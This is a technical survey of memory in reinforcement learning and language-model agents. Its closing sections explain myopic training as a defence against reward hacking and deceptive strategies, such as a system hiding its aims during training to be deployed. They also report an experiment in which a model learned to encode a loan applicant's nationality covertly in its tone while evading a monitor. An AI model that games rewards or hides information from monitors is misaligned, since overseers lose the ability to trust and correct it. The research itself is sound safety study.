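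When the same external memory was trained without the teacher, using reward-weighted regression (an algorithm that learns from reward), it failed both robot-arm tasks and succeeded from only one of the four starting points in the navigation task. The external memory therefore worked well only when training supplied targets for its contents. This fits the difficulties with free bits, since a vector of real numbers also lets the policy write any values.

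### Stronger recurrent baselines

Many papers reported that recurrent baselines did poorly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this poor performance to implementation. Their carefully tuned recurrent agent did at least as well as more specialised methods on 18 of 21 tasks from the papers that proposed those methods.

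Small implementation choices had large effects on performance. Most earlier implementations used on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's experience, while Ni and colleagues used off-policy algorithms, which also reuse older experience. Switching from one off-policy algorithm to another raised the score from 311 to 2,124 for a simulated four-legged robot that could observe its positions but not its velocities. Agents with separate recurrent networks for choosing actions and estimating values learned two simple tasks on which agents with a single shared network failed.

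The length of the training sequences also affected scores, but in no consistent direction. Shortening them from 64 steps to 5 more than doubled the score on one walking task, while lengthening them to 400 improved the score on another task by 14%. Adding past rewards to the network's inputs raised the score on a third task from 982 to 1,345. These are the largest effects that Ni and colleagues found, so a typical change would matter less. The choice between an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler variant of the LSTM) usually made little difference.

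These results weaken the case against the LSTM in the 2020 comparison, which used PPO, but don't overturn it. Ni and colleagues did not test external memories that the agent writes to. Many of their tasks also need only a short memory, since an agent can work out a velocity from a few recent positions. Their agent did solve two tasks with long-delayed consequences, using about a hundredth of the experience that a specialised method needed. In one, the reward depended on collecting a key and later using it to open a door. But the agent was still slow to train, taking 17.5 times as long as the specialised method for the same number of simulated steps on one set of tasks.

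Later results on recurrent networks are mixed. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduced a set of robot tasks that need memory, and many of them were hard for PPO with an LSTM even with frequent rewards. But newer architectures have not reliably replaced recurrent ones. *RLBenchNet* (2025) cites results in which well-tuned GRUs beat Transformer-XL, a network that uses stored past inputs, on tasks with no fixed length. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) replaced a GRU with a transformer and with a state-space model, another kind of sequence network, and performance fell in every case. That test used a single simulated walking robot whose observations flickered on and off, so it provides little evidence about long-term memory.

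*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests writing more directly. It compares recurrent networks, transformers and networks with structured memories on tasks where the agent must replace old information with new. The load-unload task also requires this, since the cart's bit must change at each end of the track. Classic recurrent networks were the most flexible and robust. The structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions, and transformers often failed at anything beyond simple retention. This is the best recent evidence against assuming that a more explicit memory is easier to use. But the paper compares architectures, whereas with an Ok buffer an ordinary policy chooses at each step whether to save.

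Part of the explanation for the strength of simple recurrent networks may lie in the belief update. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if hidden states change deterministically, a linear recurrent network can track the logarithms of the belief probabilities exactly, up to a shared constant. This is easiest to see when each state s′ can be reached from only one earlier state s. The sum in Bayes' rule then has a single term, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

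log b′(s′) = log b(s) + log ω(o | s′) + a constant

The network only has to move each number to its new position and add a term for the observation. If the transitions are nearly deterministic, a different linear network can identify the hidden state with an error that shrinks towards zero. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

A fairer test of external memory would hold more things constant than the 2020 comparison did. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), for example, every agent receives the same observations, previous actions and previous rewards through the same encoder, and trains with the same algorithm and schedule. The paper also reports the size of each network, and the GRU has about 1.3 million fewer parameters than the transformers. Equal inputs would matter especially for OAk buffers, because they record past actions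 automatically. Equal settings are not enough, because the best settings vary from task to task in Ni and colleagues' results and may also vary between memories, so each agent would also need the same amount of tuning.

An agent can also combine external and recurrent memory. *ALER* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a recurrent state and adds memory slots whose contents change only through explicit writes.

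### Traces in the world

Zhang's group added external memory partly because they had seen policies without it store information in the robot's body. A network with no internal state could sometimes solve a task that seemed to need memory by slightly varying the arm's joint angles and velocities according to what had happened earlier. The researchers compared this to counting on one's fingers.

Martin and colleagues try to measure how much internal capacity such traces can replace. Their theory concerns artifacts, observations such as the folded page that guarantee some other observation came earlier. Suppose that H is a history ending in an artifact, and that H′ is the same history without the earlier observation Oₜ₋ₖ to which the artifact points. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. By a standard identity,

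I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is how much the deleted observation adds to predicting the next one. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and already reveals the deleted observation. The agent can therefore forget that observation without predicting the next one any worse. If a history contains several artifacts that point to different observations, the agent can forget all of those observations.

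The definition of an artifact requires only that the earlier observation happened at some point, but the proof also requires knowing when. For example, muddy boots show that their owner has walked through mud, but not at which step. In a May 2026 presentation, Martin and colleagues tightened the definition by adding a condition on the steps between the two observations.

They then define externalising memory. Suppose an agent with capacity C achieves performance P in a world with artifacts. In the April paper, the agent externalises memory if no agent of the same design with capacity C or less can match P without the artifacts. The May version also requires that some agent with a larger capacity C′ does no better than P without artifacts. Otherwise, any benefit to an agent of the same size would count, even if a slightly larger agent could make up for it.

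### A grid with and without a path

The experiments use a 13 × 13 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a hidden goal and then returns to the start. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black pixels. In some versions, a visible path runs across the grid. The agents act only on what they currently see and have no internal state that changes from step to step.

Capacity here means the number of learned parameters. The simplest agents use linear Q-learning, which estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of pixels, with 16 to 576 weights per action. For each capacity, Martin and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best, then ran 30 new seeds, each with different random starting weights. For every pair of capacities, they used a one-sided test at the 0.05 level to check whether the agent that saw an artifact earned more on average than the one that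 did not.

| What the agent sees | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path with eight extra steps | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
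| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Path left by the agent | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The clearest result is in the second row, where an agent with 16 weights per action that saw the shortest path reached the goal 6,467 times on average, more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights that saw no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action, the difference between 64 and 16. But judging by their averages, the saving appears to be larger, since an agent that saw no path needed between 64 and 256 weights to do as well.

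The number of weights also determined how much these agents could see. With 16 weights, an agent saw only the central 4 × 4 pixels of its cell, and with 64 it saw the whole cell. About 10% of the pixels are black, so the chance that all 16 central pixels are blank is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%. On a grid of 169 cells, about 31 would look blank, and so identical, to the smallest agent. Some of its difficulty without a path came from this limited view, and the path helped by giving it something to see.

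The experiments with DQN, which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, avoid this problem because every network receives the full image. They show a smaller effect. An agent with a network of two 32-unit layers collected 4,442 rewards when the shortest path was visible, while an agent with three layers of the same width collected 4,179 without the path. But the two-layer agent collected 4,355 without the path, so at equal network size the path added only 2%.

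Other artifacts gave weaker results. With 16 weights, only the shortest path helped much, and agents that saw the random path did slightly worse than those that saw none. Larger linear agents showed some externalisation with every artifact. The DQN agents showed it with the longer path, the random path and the landmarks, but never with the misleading path. Martin and colleagues argue that agents cannot simply be following paths, because random paths and landmarks also helped. They count all of these gains as externalised memory, but the gains from landmarks may not involve memory. A landmark marks a location whether or not the agent has been there before, so it could help merely by making cells easier to tell apart.

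The landmark result also depends on the control group, in which agents with 400 weights oddly did worse than agents with 256. Agents with 256 weights that saw landmarks beat the 400-weight agents without artifacts by 1,223 rewards, or about 2.4 standard errors. They beat the 256-weight agents without artifacts by only 815, or about 1.4 standard errors, which would not normally count as significant. Testing every pair separately also makes at least one false positive more likely.

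### Traces the agent leaves itself

In all the versions so far, the experimenters drew the artifact before learning began. These experiments show that an agent can use information in its surroundings to make up for limited capacity, but the agent did not put that information there. The final experiment is closer to external memory, because the path appears wherever the agent walks and gradually fades. The published settings give a marked pixel an average lifetime of about 144 steps.

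Martin and colleagues ran this version only with linear Q-learning. DQN, which learns repeatedly from stored experience, could not learn a good policy while the path kept changing. The result met their test only at 256 weights, where agents that left a path earned 7,599 on average, against 6,434 for 400-weight agents without one. As with the landmarks, the comparison between agents of equal size is weaker, with a gain of 757 rewards, or about 1.4 standard errors. They also report weaker evidence at 400 weights, at the 0.11 level, but this is hard to reconcile with their averages, because the only larger agent without a path, with 576 weights, earned slightly more than the 400-weight agent with one. In the May presentation, they described the definition as "approximately satisfied in a few cases".

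An agent's weights hold what it has learned over its whole training, while an LSTM's hidden state or an Ok buffer holds what happened earlier in the current episode. Saving 48 weights is therefore not the same as saving 48 numbers in a hidden state, and even a stronger result in these experiments would not show how much recurrent memory a path could replace.

The agents also never chose to write. Each had four actions, one for each direction, and left a mark whenever it moved. Unlike an agent with an Ok buffer, it could not choose which visits to record. Martin and colleagues list as an open question whether agents can learn to leave useful traces intentionally.

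## Language-model agents trained to write text memory

Agents built on language models can choose what to record, unlike the agents in Martin and colleagues' grid, and they record it in words. A language model generates text in response to a prompt. Its weights normally stay fixed during a task, so it can use information from an earlier step only if that information is in the current prompt. Designers often give these agents a text store so that earlier information can be added to later prompts. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from maintaining these stores with hand-written rules to training agents, through reinforcement learning, to do some or all of the maintenance themselves.

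### A prompt rebuilt at every step

Suppose a program builds a new prompt at every step from the latest observation and text from the store, then throws the old prompt away. The language model is then a memoryless policy with external memory:

- The memory contents m are the text entries in the store.
- A write w is a command to add, change or delete an entry, including any new text.
- The update rule Γ is the program that carries out the command, which gives probability 1 to a single result.
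- The starting distribution η gives probability 1 to an empty store, if every task starts afresh.

The model is memoryless only between steps. Within a step, each token depends on the tokens before it, but the program discards this text after the step unless the model saves it to memory.

A large store may not fit in the prompt, so the model often sees only the entries that a search returns. The other entries are part of the hidden state. The enlarged problem is still a POMDP and the policy is still memoryless, but a fact in the store can't help until a search finds it. The text in the prompt, not the whole store, therefore has to meet Toro Icarte and colleagues' condition for a sufficiently expressive memory.

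An agent whose prompt still contains the full transcript is not memoryless in this sense, even if it also has a store. The transcript is the history of observations and actions, so the policy is history-based. Everything the agent has saved during the task came from text it can still see, so deleting the store would remove no information. The transcript records everything automatically, so even if we call it an external memory, the agent doesn't choose what goes into it. The agent's own writes become necessary once the program clears the transcript or the transcript no longer fits in the prompt.

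### AtomMem

Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, train an agent that fits this description closely. In its main tasks, the agent answers questions about 200 documents, most of them irrelevant. The documents come to about 28,000 tokens, which the program splits into chunks of about 4,000. The agent works through them as follows:

1. The program builds a prompt from the questions, the next chunk, a scratchpad, the current search query and up to six stored entries that match the query.
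2. The model responds with any number of commands. It can create, update or delete entries, rewrite the scratchpad, and read by setting a new query.
3. The program carries out the edits. The scratchpad and the results of the query appear in the next prompt.
4. After the last chunk, the model answers from its memory alone.

Like Toro Icarte's group, Huo and colleagues treat memory as part of the environment. They empty it before each task. They say a read does not alter the memory, but the query carries over to the next step and determines what the model sees there, so a read is also a small write under the definition used here.

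The agent is Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and reinforces the runs that earn more than the group's average. In the document tasks, the only reward comes at the end, for an answer that exactly matches the correct one. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the average covers eight test settings. HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts from several documents, while GAIA and WebWalkerQA require searching the web.

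| Method | HotpotQA, 200 documents | HotpotQA, 800 documents | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in the prompt | 63.5 | 62.0 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 46.0 |
| A-Mem (fixed memory rules, untrained) | 73.5 | 70.4 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 51.4 |
| AtomMem before training | 65.9 | 60.1 | 35.2 | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| MemAgent (trained) | 76.5 | 71.1 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AtomMem | 77.8 | 72.9 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 58.8 |

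Training raised AtomMem's average score by 8.5 points. Before training, it did slightly worse than A-Mem, so flexible commands alone were not enough. The fairest comparison is with MemAgent, which also learns by reinforcement but has to rewrite all its notes at every step. AtomMem leads MemAgent by only 2.1 points on average and scores lower on WebWalkerQA. When Huo and colleagues increased the number of documents to 800, the lead on the other two document benchmarks was larger, at 4.8 and 4.0 points.

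### One reward for every write

AtomMem gives run i the credit

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

and applies it to every token the model generated in that run, including its memory commands. Suppose the question is which of two films came out first. One possible write records a release date and is useful. Another records the name of a cinema and is useless. Four runs might go like this:

| Run | Saves the date | Saves the cinema | Reward | Credit for every token |
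|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | −0.5 |

In run 1, saving the date (useful) and saving the cinema (useless) both receive +0.5. The method can separate them only by comparing runs. Across the group, the credits for saving the cinema cancel out, while saving the date gets +0.5 twice. If the agent had happened not to save the cinema in run 3, this group would have reinforced the useless write too.

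Such accidents cancel out over many groups, because a write that doesn't affect the answer is as likely to occur in runs with a high reward as in runs with a low one, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose half of the runs save the date, and saving it raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.6. In a large group, the write's average credit is 0.1, while its credit in any single run is about 0.5 in either direction. It takes about 25 runs containing the write for the typical error in the average to fall to the size of the effect. Sampled writes cause this noise in any policy-gradient method, and here each run may contain dozens of them.

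The shared reward has one advantage for memory. AtomMem doesn't discount it, so a write in the first chunk gets as much credit as the final answer, whereas a myopic objective would give that write none. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that more precise credit should be possible, but say there is no clear method for measuring what each entry contributed.

### AgeMem

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, describe a system called AgeMem that spreads credit in almost the same way, although they call the method "step-wise". Its model has three commands for a lasting store (add, update and delete) and three for managing the text in its prompt, one of which retrieves stored entries. Training runs have three stages:

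1. The model encounters information in casual conversation and may save some of it.
2. The program clears the conversation but keeps the store, then introduces irrelevant messages.
3. The model receives a question and has to retrieve what it needs.

Within a stage, the model sees the conversation so far, so it is not memoryless at every step. Because the conversation is cleared after the first stage, only the store can carry information from that stage to the question.

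AgeMem's reward combines a second language model's score for the answer with scores for how well the agent managed its prompt and its memory store. The store's score depends on the fraction of entries labelled high-quality, on useful updates and deletions, and on whether retrieved entries are relevant to the question. The reward also includes penalties for overfilling the prompt or taking too many turns.

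However, AgeMem adds these scores together before assigning credit. It subtracts the group's average from the total, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives the result to every step of the run. In the film example, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the steps in a run would either all receive +1 or all receive −1. A poor entry lowers the total, which reduces the credit for good writes in the same run by just as much.

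Yu and colleagues trained two models on HotpotQA and tested them on five benchmarks, including household tasks and grid worlds. The table shows average scores.

| Model | No memory | Best rival memory system | AgeMem before training | AgeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.1 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 54.3 |

Some of this gain may come from the model getting better at following instructions or using tools in general, rather than at choosing what to save. Training the smaller model raised its score on HotpotQA itself only from 54.5 to 55.5, but raised its score on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, from 57.5 to 72.6.

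The extra reward terms also helped. On HotpotQA, the larger model's answers scored 0.454 before training, 0.509 after training on the answer score alone and 0.544 after training with the full reward. The extra terms also raised the rating of its stored memories from 0.479 to 0.533, although the full reward was itself partly based on entry quality. Since these terms also covered prompt management, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scoring memory writes.

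### Separate scores for writes

The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes an earlier system, *Memory-R1* (2025), which uses two agents. According to the survey, a memory manager learns from the accuracy of later answers whether to add, update or delete entries, or do nothing, while a separate agent selects from the retrieved entries and answers the questions. A write therefore still receives credit only after a later answer.

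*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) points out that whole runs are difficult to compare because each write changes what the agent will see later, so runs that begin identically soon have different stores. If one run loses an important fact in session 2, a good write in session 5 may still receive negative credit because the final answers are wrong. The paper describes this credit as noisy or biased. For an update like AtomMem's, which only subtracts the group's average, the main problem is noise. The different stores result from the model's own earlier writes, and their effects on later writes average out over enough runs.

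Memory-R2 reduces this noise in two ways. It scores each session's writes by how well the final store answers questions whose evidence comes from that session. It also picks some sessions at random, restores the store to its state before each one, and runs that session several times. These runs start with identical memories, so differences between their scores come from what the model did in that session. In the film example, the trainer could compare runs that saved the date with runs that didn't, and no earlier mistake would affect the comparison.

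This requires training questions labeled with where their evidence appeared. The reruns are also scored immediately after the session, so they can't show whether a write will survive later edits. Memory-R2 keeps the end-of-run scores partly for this reason, and lengthens training from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32.

A trainer can also score the memory store directly. *DeltaMem* (2026) compares the store after each session with a generated target, so writes can be scored before the agent answers a question. This gives faster feedback, but if the target omits a fact that a later question needs, the score undervalues saving that fact.

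### A controller for a frozen model

MemCon, the system in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small controller that learns which memory operation to use. After each task, the store automatically records what the agent did and whether it succeeded; the controller doesn't compose the stored text.

At each memory decision, the controller receives a short description of the situation, including the type of goal, the stage of the task, whether the agent is repeating itself and how much the memory store holds. It chooses from nine actions. Most retrieve different amounts of text or insert a plan that worked before. Two maintain the store by merging or removing entries, and one does nothing. The controller keeps a table of estimated values, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and chooses the action with the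 highest total.

The reward comes at the end of the task. Success gives 1, failure gives −0.5, and finishing quickly adds as much as 0.3. With GPT-4.1-mini, each memory decision's credit is multiplied by 0.9 for every memory decision that follows it. Suppose the agent succeeds in 15 of the 30 steps allowed, for a reward of 1.15, and the controller makes ten memory decisions. The last decision receives 1.15 and the first receives 1.15 × 0.9⁹, or 0.45, regardless of which helped more.

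Jiang and colleagues tested MemCon mainly with a store called G-Memory, comparing it with the same store under fixed retrieval rules. Over six benchmarks and three agent frameworks, GPT-4.1-mini averaged between 42.6% and 43.7% with MemCon, and between 39.0% and 40.8% without it. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, success rose from 59.7% to 67.9% in one framework. The controller alone accounted for 5.2 of those 8.2 points, and the rest came from reusable plans and a rule for tasks with two objects. Setting all the initial values to zero reduced the full system's score to 64.2%.

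Credit ends with the current task, but a maintenance action such as removing a bad entry may mainly help later tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on a sequence of 400 tasks by giving one version of the controller credit from the tasks that followed a maintenance action as well. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Fixed rules | Controller without maintenance | Full controller | Full controller with credit from later tasks |
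|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 44 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| 101–200 | 48 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| 201–300 | 47 | 57 | 61 | 62 |
| 301–400 | 45 | 56 | 64 | 65 |

Maintaining the store brought no benefit at first but added 8 points by the last hundred tasks. Credit from later tasks added only two successes in 400, too few to show that it helped. The ordinary controller also learned to maintain the store more often, although it received no credit for future benefits. One possible reason is that a successful task rewards any maintenance done during it, whether or not the maintenance contributed to the success.

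### Separating better writing from better reading

AtomMem's training changes how the model writes, searches and answers together, so its gain of 8.5 points does not measure learned writing alone. A direct test would compare how well the same model answers using memory stores written before training and stores written after it. Huo and colleagues do not report such a test.

Their other ablations give partial evidence:

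- Removing the update command lowered scores by 4.9 to 7.2 points on the three document benchmarks. Removing delete lowered them by at most 1.3.
- Retrieving random entries instead of the closest matches lowered the average from 66.5 to 59.1, so search quality mattered about as much as training did.
- Retrieving 12 entries instead of six raised the average by only 0.7 points.
- An agent trained with searchable entries but no scratchpad gained little from training.

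The last result may be due to how the agent reads each memory. The scratchpad is in every prompt, so a better scratchpad note can help immediately, while a better database entry helps only if the agent also searches for it.

Huo and colleagues also retrained the agent with at most 20 entries in its database, telling it about the limit and encouraging it to delete. It updated and deleted more often and created fewer entries. Because of those instructions, and because they don't report how the change in behaviour affected accuracy, the experiment doesn't show how much a larger store helps.

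AgeMem comes closer to isolating the effect of learning to write memory. In one version, the model could learn to use the three storage commands, while a standard search handled retrieval. Training raised its HotpotQA score from 45.8 to about 52.1. The search method did not change, but the model may also have learned to answer better. Memory-R2 avoids this problem during training by keeping the answering model fixed, so any increase in reward has to come from better stored memories.

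MemCon provides the clearest evidence about store size. After 400 tasks, the full controller held 176 insights, compared with 398 without maintenance, and a larger share of what it retrieved was relevant (62.5% compared with 43.8%). The gain from maintenance therefore did not come from storing more. However, the controller only chose among ready-made maintenance operations, so the result does not show whether an agent can learn what to write.

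### Whether a fast store becomes working memory

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, argue that a memory store counts as part of an agent's working memory if the agent consults it while working and if reading and writing take little time compared with a reasoning step. A database across a network may take 110 milliseconds to respond, while one inside the agent's own program takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

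They tested the effect of the memory store's speed on two GPT-5 models without training them. Each model handled 24 security alerts, 12 of which were duplicates, but could see only its recent exchanges. Before each investigation, a program checked the store for an earlier match. The checks could take at most 100 milliseconds in total per turn. With the fast store, the agents repeated no investigations. They repeated about 1.5 on average when each check was delayed by 15 milliseconds, and 7.2 when the delay was 110 milliseconds.

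The difference is large because a check that takes 110 milliseconds can't finish within the 100-millisecond limit, so the slowest condition effectively switches the checks off. Khan and Lipizzi note that the delay never changed what a check returned. The study also used only five sets of alerts per condition. It shows that a slow store can be useless under a tight deadline, much as separate writes can use up too many of an agent's steps. It does not show that speed changes what kind of memory a store is, and the equivalence between external memory and internal state doesn't depend on speed.

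In the other experiment, agents had to recall five facts from a conversation after most of it had left the prompt. They saved the same facts to a memory store several times in different words, then retrieved only eight entries, so duplicates crowded out facts they needed. When a program blocked near-duplicates without telling the agent, GPT-5-mini's average rose from 3.6 facts to 5, with the same instructions for reading and answering. Agents with no store also recalled all five facts when told to repeat them in every reply. This cost more than using the store, but only in longer conversations.

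## What a myopic objective does to memory writes

Some AI-safety researchers study myopic objectives, which credit each decision only for rewards that arrive within a short window. These objectives are designed to exclude the long-range credit that AtomMem's training gives to memory writes.

### Myopia over a step and over an episode

A myopic objective can cover a single step or a whole episode. Under one-step myopia, γ is 0 and each decision is credited only with its immediate reward. Under one-episode myopia, a decision is also credited with later rewards, but only those in the same episode. Chess programs usually learn under one-episode myopia, so training can reward them for giving up a queen to win twenty moves later, but not for losing one game to make the next one easier.

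*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, describes a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that multiplies the next episode's rewards by δ should press the button only if δ is below 0.1, so that 1 − 10δ is positive. Myopic agents have δ = 0, so they press it whether they count rewards over one step or the whole episode. If the −10 arrived one step later in the same episode, only the one-step agent would still press it.

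Pressing the button lowers the total reward over the two episodes, yet the essay treats it as the desired behaviour. Refraining has the same structure as a kind of deception that worries safety researchers, in which an agent accepts less reward now to gain more later. For example, a system might hide its aims during training so that its developers deploy it. An agent indifferent to later reward has no reason to give up present reward for future influence.

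*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns one-step myopia into a training method. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. It targets hacks where an early step prepares a later one. With γ at 0, the early step gets no credit for the later reward. To keep the agent useful, an overseer also rewards steps that look likely to help later. Farquhar and colleagues prove, within a formal model of incentives, that such an agent has an incentive to control its current reward but not any later state or reward. They expect the method to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent can't easily learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

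*Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition. A network trained on immediate rewards could still end up pursuing a longer-term goal. How γ affects a memory write during training is a narrower question, and a small task is enough to work it out.

### One bit and two steps

At step 1, the agent sees a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has one bit of external memory, which starts at 0, and it can write a 1 there. At step 2, it sees only the memory and gets a reward of 1 if it names the original bit. Step 1 gives no reward. We assume for now that the agent uses separate parameters for the two steps.

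If the agent samples its write, a policy-gradient method adjusts the probability of that write in proportion to its credit:

r₁ + γr₂

With r₁ = 0 and γ = 0, the credit for writing is 0 in every episode, whatever the agent writes or answers, so training leaves the writing probabilities unchanged. The answer still improves because r₂ is its immediate reward. This assumes that γ = 0 applies afresh at each decision. If it applied only once, to the return from the start of the episode, the answer wouldn't be trained either. If the untrained writes match the bit 60% of the time, for example, the agent learns to follow its memory and its accuracy stops improving at 60%.

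Now suppose that writing a 1 costs 0.01 and that the step-2 policy names whatever the memory contains. After seeing a 1, the agent gets credit of −0.01 + γ for writing a 1 and 0 for leaving the memory alone. If it writes a 1 with probability p, its expected credit is p(γ − 0.01), which changes with p at the rate

γ − 0.01

Writing after seeing a 1 therefore increases the agent's return only when γ exceeds 0.01. After seeing a 0, the agent should not write at any γ. At γ = 0 it learns never to write, so the memory always contains 0 and half of its answers are wrong. It avoids an average writing penalty of 0.005 per episode but loses 0.5 in reward.

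A merely low discount factor would not have this effect. If the answer comes n steps after the write, writing is worthwhile when γⁿ exceeds 0.01. At γ = 0.5 that holds for delays of up to six steps, and at γ = 0.9 for up to 43. Writes with a small penalty and a large benefit therefore remain worthwhile under all but the most severe discounting.

### A loan decision with the same structure

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested a larger version of the bit task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality. At step 2, it accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text, which is its only memory of step 1. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time, so secretly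 encoding nationality in the text increases the reward at step 2.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to do this through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With one-step training, it did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality. Both versions kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the penalty did not distinguish them. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the myopic model's stayed about the same. This held across five training runs of each.

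The rewritten text consists of sampled tokens, so no gradient from the loan decision can pass back through it. Setting γ to 0 was enough to stop the later reward from shaping this sampled write. The experimenters built the task so that a hidden message would earn reward, which makes it a good test of the mechanism but weak evidence of how often such messages arise elsewhere.

### The same bit in a hidden state

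Suppose the agent keeps the bit in a hidden state instead. At step 1, a network computes a number z between 0 and 1, and at step 2 it names 1 with probability z. Storing a 1 still lowers the step-1 reward, which is −0.01z. If the network saw a 1, its expected step-2 reward is z.

Keep γ at 0, so that training adds up the immediate rewards of the two steps. A small increase in z changes their sum at the rate

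d(−0.01z)/dz + d(z)/dz = −0.01 + 1 = 0.99

γ does not appear in the second term, because the step-2 reward is the immediate reward for the answer, and the answer depends on z. Backpropagation through time carries this derivative back to z and on to the weights that computed it. The step-2 reward therefore trains the step-1 computation at full strength, as if γ were 1.

A programmer can cut this path by detaching the hidden state, which makes the training software treat z as a fixed number at step 2. The second term then becomes zero and the rate is −0.01, the same as for a sampled write with γ = 0.

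| Memory | γ | Signal from step 2 | Rate of change after seeing a 1 | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled write | 0.9 | yes, as discounted credit for the write | +0.89 | 100% |
| Sampled write | 0 | no | −0.01 | 50% |
| Hidden state, gradient intact | 0 | yes, through backpropagation | +0.99 | 100% |
| Hidden state, gradient cut | 0 | no | −0.01 | 50% |

Setting γ = 0 does not by itself determine whether training shapes memory for future use. The designer must also specify which choices count as decisions and which gradients can pass between steps. If the gradient through a hidden state z is cut between steps, raising γ would not help train z for later use, because the network does not sample z.

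Cutting the gradient does not necessarily remove the memory. If storing has no penalty, the network keeps writing whatever its starting weights produce. Suppose z is 0.6 after a 1 and 0.4 after a 0. A step-2 policy that can learn to distinguish those two numbers will answer correctly every time, even though nothing trained step 1 to help it. It can't do the same with a sampled write that matches the bit 60% of the time, because the randomness has already destroyed some of the information.

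### Cutting the gradient in language models

Language models are a large-scale example of the hidden-state case. During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Most models are transformers, which compute hidden states at every position and make them available to later positions through a mechanism called attention. The text comes from a fixed dataset, so a prediction cannot change what comes next, and the loss at each position measures only the prediction of the next token. The objective is therefore myopic over one step. But ordinary training does not cut the gradient between positions, so losses at later positions also train the hidden states at earlier ones.

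Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked how much this matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguished two reasons why a hidden state might help later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is useless now. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps the present prediction also happens to help later ones. To separate the two, they trained models with the gradient to past hidden states cut, which removes the incentive for pre-caching but leaves breadcrumbs.

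The first task rewards pre-caching. The model receives a random number xₙ at each position. With probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it repeats xₙ. A small transformer can do this by calculating sin(10xₙ) as each number arrives and adding up the stored results when it needs the sum. The ordinary models did so even at p = 0.01, where a stored result has a 90% chance of never being used. Their loss, divided by p, was at most 0.096. For models trained with the gradient cut, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

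Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch in several ways.

| Training of GPT-2 | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Gradient to past hidden states cut | 3.40 |
| Past hidden states supplied by a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the model with the cut gradient kept 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. Most of what GPT-2 stores for later is therefore a by-product of predicting the next token. The model that read a frozen model's hidden states didn't have to prepare anything for later tokens, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than with ordinary training. Preparing for later tokens therefore reduces GPT-2's present accuracy very little, much like the 0.01 in the bit task.

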